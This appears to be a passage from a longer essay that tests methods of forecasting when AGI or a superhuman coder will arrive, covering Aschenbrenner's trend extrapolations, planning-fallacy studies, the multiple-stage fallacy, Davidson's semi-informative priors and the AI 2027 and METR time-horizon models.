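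The forecast is a timeline based on extended trends and expert judgement. It's hard to score as written, because "strikingly plausible" isn't a probability. If no such model exists at the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner can say that it was plausible and didn't happen. The forecast would be testable if it gave such a model a better than even chance of existing by then, though he may not accept that wording.

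Aschenbrenner stated his trends explicitly. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, which together multiply effective compute by ten each year. The measured rates mentioned earlier, 3.6 for compute and 3 for algorithms, multiply to almost the same figure. His forecast and those later measurements both draw partly on Epoch AI's data, so they aren't fully independent.

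He also compared GPT-2 in 2019 to a preschool child and GPT-4 in 2023 to a clever high-school student, and said that another jump of that size by 2027 would reach the level of an expert. If we follow McDermott's advice and call the models G0002 and G0004, the measurements still show that test scores rose with effective compute, but they don't show that the next jump ends at "AI researcher". That conclusion comes from the human labels, which assume that machines will progress through the same stages as children, and they might not.

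Aschenbrenner knew that larger models alone wouldn't be enough, so his argument also depends on "unhobbling", which means removing limitations that stop a model from using abilities it already has. He compared the models of 2024 to a person who has to answer a hard math problem with the first thing that comes to mind. The table lists the limitations he expected developers to remove. It also includes a shortage of training text, which he discussed separately as a serious risk.

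| Limitation in 2024 | How he expected it to go away | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models answered without thinking first | Training them to reason at length and correct mistakes | Largely gone. OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024 and others followed |
| They could hardly use a computer | Giving them a screen, mouse and keyboard | Much reduced. The best score on OSWorld rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, about the level of the people first tested on it |
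| They worked only in short exchanges | Learning to plan and carry out long projects | Partly gone. They can write software for hours, but Naam's evidence suggests much shorter limits on messy real work |
| They had no lasting memory and didn't know the user's business | Something like the first weeks of a new job | Partly gone. They can keep notes and read very long documents, which is less than learning a job through practice |
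| Developers were running out of internet text | New training methods | Eased for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Less clear elsewhere |

Aschenbrenner did well on the items that were easiest to define. Anyone who thought in 2024 that step-by-step reasoning or using a computer would hold AI up for a decade badly overestimated how hard those problems were. Reasoning seems to have contributed more than he expected, and larger training runs less. He expected the leading models of 2027 to use 100 to 1,000 times as much training computation as GPT-4, while GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much.

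The remaining items are vaguer, and Aschenbrenner set no test for them. He compared a 2024 model to a clever new employee who had arrived five minutes ago, and suggested that giving it the company's documents and messages would fix much of the problem. This assumes that most of what an experienced employee knows has been written down. Dreyfus thought that much of human skill can't be written down, and if that is true of office work, giving the model these records will help less than Aschenbrenner expected.

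His calculation about thinking time also has a hidden premise, that a model can use millions of tokens (short pieces of text) productively. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens, so millions of productive tokens would equal months of work. But using them productively is the hard part, and a million tokens of drifting or repetitive reasoning don't equal a month's work. His estimate of what extra thinking would add relied on results from programs that play board games, where a program can always tell who won.

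Armstrong's check shows the same dependence. If people had published so few worked solutions to problems that models gained little from writing out their reasoning, computing and algorithms could still have followed much the same trends until 2024, but one of the main items on Aschenbrenner's list would have failed. The lines on his graphs therefore don't support the unhobbling part of his forecast, although he wrote that believing the forecast only required "believing in straight lines on a graph".

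The largest unstated premise is that the list is complete. It contains the limitations people had noticed by 2024, and removing them all produces an AI researcher only if no others appear. This resembles the second version of the program in McDermott's paper, except that developers have since built a good part of it. The deadline is still more than a year away, and Lifland and colleagues reached a similar date by a different method.

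### How well the methods work

Armstrong called his check "very informal and subjective", and two years later he and his colleagues still described it as new. They concluded that these tools together provide "only weak evidence" about whether a prediction is reliable.

In Armstrong and colleagues' own case studies, the tools would have favoured the Dartmouth organisers over Dreyfus, who turned out to be more reliable. Dreyfus knew the field's work well and made claims that people could check, but Armstrong and colleagues don't think these were strong reasons to believe him in 1965.

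A weak check can do little to identify bad forecasts. Suppose that half of all forecasts are bad, and that 80% of bad forecasts fail the check, but so do 60% of good ones. Failing the check then raises the probability that a forecast is bad from 50% to only 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%.

Armstrong and colleagues also knew how most of their cases had turned out before they analysed them. They extracted three predictions from Searle's 1980 paper, for example, and judged that two had come true, including the failure of programs that relied on suggestive labels. But they chose the wording of those predictions more than thirty years after the paper. A proper test, which they didn't run, would have assessors who don't know the results apply the tools to old forecasts, then check whether the forecasts that pass did better.

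Kurzweil's record comes closest to testing the counterfactual check. His grand law failed the check, but the narrower trend in computing passed, and the predictions he based on that trend impressed Armstrong and colleagues. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a single forecaster. Shanteau's table has better support because it came from research on many professions. It also fits the finding, from a small sample, that experts and non-experts give similar dates for AGI.

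Some of Mitchell's examples can now be checked too. She was right that none of the predictions about self-driving cars for 2020 had come true. But in mid-2021 she listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. She also criticised Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for predicting that larger hardware would let machines understand documents at a human level. Much larger networks, without bodies, now summarise and answer questions about documents well enough for a great deal of professional work. Mitchell could fairly question whether this is understanding, given her warning about names. But Hinton's view would still have been more useful for forecasting what machines would be able to do.

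All four of her fallacies and the complexity brake are reasons to expect AI later. Checks of this kind find difficulties that optimists left out, but miss those that pessimists added unnecessarily. Armstrong's check can find both. For example, if research on the brain had stopped in 1990, programs that translate, converse and write software would probably still have arrived at about the same time, because their makers relied on data, faster chips and methods that mostly didn't come from later neuroscience. That counts against any forecast that assumed AI would require a full theory of the brain.

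## Does splitting a forecast into steps help?

To avoid overlooking a sub-problem, a forecaster can list every step, estimate each one and combine the estimates. Psychologists have tested versions of this method on people making predictions about their own work. Two forecasters applied it to AGI and estimated a probability below 1% that it would arrive by 2043.

### Why people finish late

The planning fallacy is the belief that your own project will go to plan even though you know that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses to predict when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average, but took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the whole group finished by their best-estimate date, and fewer than half finished by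 the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

Students' predictions were overconfident as well as too early. In a second study, students were 74% sure on average of finishing a school assignment by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. In a third, students said their thoughts aloud while predicting. About 71% of those thoughts were plans for the task, 7% concerned past experience and 3% what might go wrong.

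The fourth study tried to correct the error. Students had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. Some first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, and some of these also described how they could end up finishing this exercise equally close to its deadline. In a fifth study, other students predicted when those who had done neither would finish.

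| Who predicted, and how | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Students who recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Students who also linked it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Outsiders predicting for the unprompted students | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |

Remembering the past made little difference until students connected it to the task. Making this connection removed the bias, because predictions that were too late now balanced those that were too early, but the errors were as large as before. The outsiders tended to predict dates that were too late. If AI research is similar, the people building AGI will tend to name dates that are too early, and onlookers may name dates that are too late.

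Writing a thesis is only loosely comparable to developing AGI. A thesis student knows what the finished work looks like and that thousands of people have produced one. AGI has no such precedent, and Thomas found that people estimate how long a task will take more accurately when they have already done all or much of it. AI research also has many competing teams, growing budgets and tools that may speed up the work. The fact that thesis students took 1.6 times as long as they predicted therefore doesn't justify multiplying an AGI forecast by 1.6.

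The bias isn't universal among students either. *Procrastination and the Planning Fallacy* (Pychyl, Morin and Salmon, 2000) compared 32 students' study plans for exams with their logs and found no overall optimism. But *Backward planning*, a later paper on predicting completion times, cites many studies of personal, academic and office tasks that did find it.

### Listing the parts

Kruger and Evans (2004), in *If you don't want to be late, enumerate*, suspected that people underestimate how long a task will take partly because they don't think of everything it involves. They ran five experiments on holiday shopping, getting ready for a date, formatting a document (twice) and preparing food. Participants who listed the parts first gave longer estimates in all five. In the last three their estimates were also less biased, and listing made more difference when a task had more parts. Moher,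 in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, also attributes some of the planning fallacy to people's incomplete idea of the steps.

Later results are mixed. Huang (2021) had online workers break up a to-do list and found that this did not reduce the planning fallacy. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that listing parts lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance rather than missing knowledge. Much of the uncertainty about AGI is missing knowledge, so listing parts may help less with an AGI forecast than with an estimate for an everyday task such as shopping.

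Tversky and Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description makes the same event seem more likely. They asked students to estimate the probabilities of different causes of death in the United States. Students gave natural causes 58%, but when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53%.

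More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so detail improved the first answer and made the second much worse. Hints from the list don't fully explain the students' answers. In another study, each person estimated the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the person's own phone number, and the average answers for the ten digits added up to nearly 200%.

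Forecasters tend to find an outcome more likely after detailing the ways it could happen, whether that outcome is AI stalling or succeeding. This may contribute to the gap between the dates researchers give for all tasks and for all occupations.

### Ten steps to 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a good record in forecasting competitions. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they took to mean at most $25 an hour. To count, it also had to be in use on a large scale by 2043.

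They listed ten things that all had to happen, and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
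| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The second step is the least familiar. People learn most jobs by trying, seeing the result and trying again, and a faster computer wouldn't shorten the time it takes to bake a hundred soufflés one after another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that if AGI had to learn its jobs this way, a machine invented in the 2030s would still be in training in 2043.

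The cost step lowers the overall probability most. They estimated the brain's computation at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, which would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023. Because AGI might need far more or far less computation than a brain, they gave equal weight to ten possible requirements, ranging from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to more than a thousand brains. They thought chips would probably become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective. About 16% of the resulting combinations cost less than $25 an hour. Another 10% or so cost almost exactly $25, so the answer depends heavily on the exact threshold.

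Their brain estimate also includes a factor of about 1,000 for the complexity of real neurons, based on a seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to match a simulated cell. A much smaller network later matched the same cell. Removing the whole factor, which may be too much, and changing nothing else raises the cost step from 16% to about 46% and the final answer from 0.4% to 1.1%. The outdated result therefore had a large effect on one step, but it explains only a little of the gap between their forecast and those of forecasters who expected AGI by 2043.

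### How the steps have fared

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that the algorithms were missing, citing slow progress on walking robots, simulated worms, self-driving cars and the automation of radiology. Three years later, the simulated worm is still unfinished and hospitals still need radiologists. But a model of the fruit fly, a larger animal, has predicted some of the fly's behaviour, and Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders weren't certain that AI would match human drivers on cost and quality by 2043, although they also said that commercial success this decade wouldn't surprise them.

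The learning step now looks easier for work that a computer can check. Developers have trained models in mathematics and programming on huge numbers of parallel attempts, so the models did not need decades of experience. It is unknown whether this extends to jobs where results take months to appear.

Cost now looks like a smaller obstacle for desk work. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, the rate Aschenbrenner used, an hour of thought is 6,000 tokens. That would cost 15 cents at $25 per million tokens, the price Anthropic charged for output from its strongest model in late 2025. The comparison is rough because a model may use many times more tokens than a person on the same job, and no such model can do every job. Still, systems that write software for hours run on far less computing power than the estimate of 10²⁰ FLOP per second implies.

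Robots have become cheaper faster than they have become useful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a $200,000 robot would be cheap enough if it lasted 20,000 hours, since it would then cost $10 an hour. The Chinese company Unitree began selling a small humanoid for $16,000 in 2024, but it can't do most manual work.

Chip production has grown quickly. In early 2023 Nvidia's data-centre sales were about $16 billion a year, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders converted to roughly 20,000 silicon wafers. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) gives data-centre sales of $89 billion for a single quarter, about 22 times the earlier rate. Even if revenue per wafer has tripled, those sales represent about 150,000 wafers a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AGI might require between 70,000 and 200 million wafers a year, of much better chips, so production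 is now above the bottom of their range but far below the top.

The last five steps can't be scored yet. If the risks of war, pandemic and depression were spread evenly over the twenty years, the forecast's figures would give just over a 90% chance that none of the three would derail AI between mid-2023 and late 2026. Three years without such a derailment are therefore almost no evidence against those figures.

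### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six hurdles, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and multiplied the probabilities (Scientific American, *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*). The article argues that the hurdles weren't independent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that once Trump had cleared four of them, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5). By then, prediction markets gave him 74%.

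A forecaster can make almost any event look very unlikely by listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying is correct if the list and the conditional probabilities are correct, but both are easy to get wrong.

People are reluctant to assign 95% to something they don't understand, and multiplying the probabilities of many steps compounds their caution. Ten steps at 60% each give a combined probability of 0.6%, while ten at 90% each give 35%, nearly 60 times as much. Few forecasters could say with confidence whether an unsolved research problem deserves 60% or 90%.

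Steps also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success if it's easy and 25% if it's hard. Any one step then has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. The right answer is ½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.25¹⁰, or about 30%. The mistake is to use 60% for every step, even though each success makes it more likely that AGI is easy to build. The correct conditional probabilities rise from 60% for the first step to 80% for the second and 90% for the third, then approach 95%.

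The other common mistake is to treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it. Someone who thinks AI could transform the economy through desk work alone would remove robots from the list, though that also changes the definition of the event. Timing also matters, because the 30% risk of war covers twenty years. If AGI could arrive in ten, the risk would be only about 16%, assuming it is spread evenly.

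Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these objections. They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but said they had kept the steps general enough to cover many designs, and that their only narrow assumption was that AGI would run on silicon transistors. They also said they had imagined the earlier steps succeeding when they estimated the later ones. They expected a world close to AGI to build chip factories much faster, but also to have more regulation and a greater danger of war, because a rival government might fear losing its power.

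They invited readers to enter their own numbers, and predicted that few would get above 10%. Suppose a critic gives the two software steps 90% each, uses 46% for cost and leaves out the robot step. The total is still about 6.5%. Raising chip production to 90% as well brings it to 13%. So the method can give an answer above 1%, but a critic has to disagree about several steps at once to get there. We should expect critics to do that if the steps are correlated, because someone who finds one step easier than the forecasters did will usually find the others easier too.

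*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* applies the same criticism in reverse, to lists of alternative routes where only one has to succeed. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one works. If each really has a 1% chance, the total is under 10%. A forecaster who says "scaling, or brain simulation, or some new idea" can make AGI seem close just by adding routes.

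### Forecasting without steps

The outside view bases a forecast on how similar projects turned out, without listing steps. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) describes a team in Israel, including Kahneman, that was writing a school course on decision-making. Members estimated that it would take another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on such courses, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Minutes earlier, he had made an optimistic estimate himself. The team finished eight years later.

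PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes an outside view procedure in which the forecaster collects similar projects, works out the spread of their results and compares the present project with them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues applied a simpler version to large projects by comparing predicted costs with actual ones. The essay *Planning Fallacy* calls the outside view fairly reliable for anything broadly similar to past projects. Even for such projects, it can overcorrect. The students in Buehler and colleagues' fourth study remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, and if they had predicted the same again, their dates would have been far too late.

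AGI has no obvious set of similar projects. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treated each year of AI research as a trial that might succeed. The forecaster chooses a probability *f* for the first year by looking at other ambitious technologies and research goals. After *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is

1 ÷ (1/f + n),

and the chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is

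m ÷ (1/f + n + m − 1).

Davidson's central value for *f* was 1/300. If research began in 1956, 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in the sixteen years to 2036 was 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15), or about 4%. He also counted trials by the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, both of which were growing quickly, and his overall estimate was about 8%.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of comparison class. The same calculation gives 9% if AGI resembles technologies with a first-year chance of 1/100, and 1.5% if that chance is 1/1,000. Counting from 2000 raises the 9% to 12%. A person who already thinks AGI is near can usually find a class that supports that view.

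The yearly version of the formula also doesn't account for progress short of AGI. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, AI went from GPT-3 to systems that write software for hours, yet the formula lowers the chance of AGI in the next year from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson meant it as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using what they knew about AI. But those adjustments bring back the judgements the outside view was supposed to avoid.

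### When to split

Splitting a forecast into steps is most likely to correct a date that is too early when the forecaster has left out an unavoidable step, as Moravec and Kurzweil did with training. Splitting tends to produce a date that is too late when one advance can complete several steps. Cotra's allowance for separate advances in vision, language and movement had that effect.

A forecaster can guard against a date that is too late by allowing for the chance that each step is unnecessary, as in the earlier example with three sub-problems. It also helps to start with the last step and estimate how likely it would be if all the others had already succeeded. If that estimate is much higher than the probability in the table, the forecaster has probably estimated that step as though nothing else had changed.

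## Testing the numerical models of 2025 and 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave each step towards AGI a probability and multiplied the probabilities. In one of the two models in *Timelines Forecast*, published alongside the scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) instead estimated how long each step would take and added up the durations. They also released the code, so other people could change the inputs and look for mistakes.

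Both models forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, 30 times as fast. It must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers. This milestone is much narrower than AGI because it covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones are worth doing. The models also assume that no catastrophe or deliberate slowdown interferes.

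The simpler model extends METR's measurements of time horizons. In early 2025 the best public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. METR had found horizons doubling every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024, and Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months. They also had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic said a month and a half. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he required ten years, 20 times as long, on METR's tasks, mainly because those tasks leave out some of the difficulties of real work and the people METR timed weren't the best experts.

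The program ran thousands of times, drawing most of its inputs at random from ranges, and accounted for AI speeding up its own development. The median date was 2027 with either forecaster's inputs. After allowing for influences outside the models, Jurkovic estimated 2028 and Lifland estimated 2030.

The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 in the scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, for example, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030.

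### Giving each gap a duration

Lifland put more weight on the other model, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts when AI matches roughly the best human score on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic listed what such a system still couldn't do at an AI company and, for each gap, described an achievement that would show it had been crossed. Each achievement includes all the earlier ones, so the times needed to cross the gaps are added together. The table gives median estimates of those times in months, at the pace of progress in 2024. The last column comes from professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

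| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long software tasks with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complexity | The same in programs of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that have to fit together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
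| Specialisation | Work on the exact projects AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run in far more copies than there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Unknown | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

A list like this shows where the forecasters disagree. FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's, and 12 of those months come from their estimates of how long AI will take to learn to work without constant feedback. One of FutureSearch's reasons was that AI agents working on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about 3 times. An agent that depends on constant scoring may do badly when it has no score to check. Lifland thought that an AI able to manage month-long projects would already have learned most of what it needs to work without a score.

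The list also makes mistakes easier to find. Lifland later realised that he had confused making the AI cheaper with being able to run more copies of it. Correcting this changes the estimate for the cost and speed gap from 6.9 months to about 9 or 22, depending on the data.

The "anything else" row covers difficulties nobody had thought of. Lifland's 80% range was 1 to 30 months, so he gave about a 10% chance that unlisted obstacles would take more than two and a half years at the 2024 pace. He had no data for this, but a reader who thinks 10% is too low can change it. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply concedes that people once made this mistake with chess, but argues that with earlier benchmarks it was generally clearer that solving them would leave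 AI far from human-level. That may be so, but it wasn't clear to the early researchers who thought chess was the core of intellect.

*Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch set its overall date about a year later than its model's date to account for nontechnical obstacles: governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, and companies might not make superhuman coding their top priority.

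Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which put the starting point in 2026. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) found that the program never used this curve. It used a separate range that each forecaster had entered. Lifland and Jurkovic had also assumed that the scores would level off at about 2.0. When titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, estimated the ceiling from the data instead, he got about 0.6, which suggested that AI was already near its maximum. He didn't believe this, and by the end of 2025 the best score was 1.13. A higher ceiling was therefore a reasonable assumption, but it didn't come from the past scores.

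### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The largest disagreement about these models is over the shape of the horizon trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. AI's contribution to its own development was additional to this.

If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

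T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

months. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10*T*. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028.

Going from a one-hour horizon to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 7.4 doublings. That takes 33 months at a steady rate and 24 months if the doublings accelerate. Starting from 15 minutes requires two more doublings, which add 9 months in the steady case but only 4 in the accelerating one. In the accelerating case, the two extra doublings take 8.6 months, but once the horizon reaches an hour, the next doubling takes 3.6 months instead of 4.5, and going from one hour to 167 hours takes nearly five months less.

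The next table shows how many months it takes to reach different horizons from 15 minutes, leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| How much shorter each doubling is | One month | Ten years | A thousand years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42 | 73 | 103 | Never |
| 5% | 34 | 51 | 62 | 90 |
| 10% | 28 | 37 | 41 | 45 |
| 15% | 23 | 28 | 29 | 30 |

Suppose a forecaster requires a ten-year horizon but overlooks difficulties that raise the correct requirement to a thousand years. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, correcting the mistake delays the forecast date by two and a half years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the correction delays it by four months, and no requirement could delay it by more than about eight months. A forecaster who assumes such acceleration therefore also assumes that any difficulty that can be represented as a longer horizon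 will hardly delay AI.

titotal made a similar point about the starting horizon. Another reader had rerun the program with a start of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because 15 nanoseconds is an earlier point on the same curve. On that curve, doublings at 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years each. This deals with the nanosecond example, but it doesn't show that doublings had begun to speed up by 2025.

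The case for acceleration has two parts. METR pointed out in 2025 that an AI able to do everything experts can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate. A horizon that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite, so if anyone builds such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than that. The AI Futures Project adds that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. titotal thinks long tasks may be harder to learn because there are fewer examples of them. He thinks an amateur with tutorials can often do a one-week job, but a one-year job takes someone with years of experience.

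METR's argument is sound given its definition, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Lifland tried to estimate this from his experience as a programmer, without first working out what his answers would imply for the model. His comparison of tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling of the horizon is about 7% easier than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. So he expected most of the acceleration to come at horizons much longer than any AI had reached, and thought his formula was too aggressive at short horizons. He kept the formula in his next model, with a median of 8%, because he found nothing better that was equally simple.

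The model that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 has 33 inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing only the acceleration input could move that model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 inputs, which makes it easier to see which ones its date depends on but doesn't make the date more accurate.

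By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues agreed that the dispute over acceleration could lead to "vastly different predictions", and they added two methods that don't rely on time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how much faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. They take the uplift minus one, estimate how often it doubles, and extend the trend to the level they expect of an automated coder. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast today and an automated coder would make them 5 times as fast, the uplift minus one has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which is three doublings. At six months each, that takes a year and a half. The required uplift is still a judgement, but forecasters can now compare the result with the horizon estimate, and a disagreement may reveal a wrong guess.

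### What time horizons leave out

METR usually quotes the horizon at 50% reliability. In its 2025 data, the horizon at 80% was about five times shorter, a gap of 2.3 doublings, or ten months of progress if each doubling takes 4.5 months. The horizon shrinks further at higher reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* covers software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, which should suit AI well. Even for these tasks, it estimates that the horizon at 90% reliability would be hours or days rather than months, and would depend heavily on which tasks were chosen.

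Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", and Jurkovic used the ratings to estimate how far AI's performance on the messier half lagged behind its performance on the tidier half. On tasks shorter than an hour, the best AI of February 2025 did about as well on messy tasks as an AI from November 2023 did on tidy ones, a lag of 15 months. On longer tasks the lag was 7 months, but the best success rate on the messy ones was about 10%, so this estimate is based on very few successes.

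The human times are also a problem, because METR timed competent people who were new to the code they worked on. On real issues from METR's own software, these people took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A task that METR counts as an hour may therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. The difference matters less on long tasks, because people have time to learn the code as they go.

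A horizon of 90 minutes was clearly too low a requirement for AI to replace programmers. The people METR timed, like AI models, failed more often on longer tasks, and scoring them the same way gives them a horizon of only about 90 minutes. Jurkovic took this as a reason to set a low requirement, since AI might match people at many coding tasks once it reached the same score. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over ten times as long, and AI companies still employed programmers.

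METR also said that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its current set of tasks can't support them. Longer tasks are expensive to add. To time three people on each of 20 month-long tasks, someone would have to pay for five years of skilled work. Unfortunately, horizons of more than a few hours are just what forecasters need to measure to tell steady doubling from acceleration. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the two curves give these horizons at 80% reliability:

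| Time since March 2025 | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Two years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| Three years | 64 hours | About 5 working years |

After a year, the two predicted horizons would be too close to distinguish with noisy data. By the time the difference was obvious, both would be too long to measure with METR's existing tasks, since a horizon of 10 hours at 80% reliability corresponds to about 50 hours at 50%. METR also warned in 2025 that the faster growth since 2024 could be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents.

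### Which abilities are missing?

The wider argument about short timelines is over abilities that the models may have left out or understated. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, what would take a decade. Longterm Wiki (2025) records his answer as "Actually making it work." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI claims, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report of an article in *The Guardian*. On the other side, *AI 2027* opens by citing predictions from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI will arrive within five years.

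These people often talk past each other because they don't say what result would change their minds. They could name such a result for each of the four abilities they argue about most.

**Learning on the job.** Patel has argued that today's models don't get better at a job with practice, as employees do, and that this limits their value more than a lack of raw intelligence does. Lifland and Jurkovic have no row for this. The closest is specialisation, which they gave 1.7 and 0.4 months because adapting a model to a particular use is usually quick. But engineers have to adapt a model to a company's projects, while an employee learns without anyone arranging it.

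To test Patel's claim that AI doesn't learn on the job, a company could give an AI and a new employee the same job for six months, then compare the AI with a new copy and the employee with a new hire, after both newcomers have read the same notes. Patel is right if the experienced employee is far better than the new hire but the experienced AI is no better than the new copy. Even then, AI wouldn't need to learn on the job if the new copy already did the work as well as the experienced employee.

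**Reliability.** Marcus has argued for years that language models make too many unpredictable mistakes to be trusted with important work, and Karpathy's answer to Patel is consistent with that concern. An AI that succeeds at 80% of month-long tasks would complete five in a row only 33% of the time if nobody corrected its mistakes (0.8⁵). Lifland required an 80% success rate but thought a group of programmers would score somewhat below 50% on the same measure, since half of successful attempts take longer than the typical time. People still finish large projects because they notice and correct their errors.

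The ratio between an AI's horizon at 50% reliability and its horizon at 99% on the same tasks is the useful number here. If the ratio stays constant as models improve, 99% reliability follows 50% reliability by a fixed number of doublings and isn't a separate sub-problem. If the ratio keeps growing, Marcus has identified a real obstacle that the headline horizon doesn't show.

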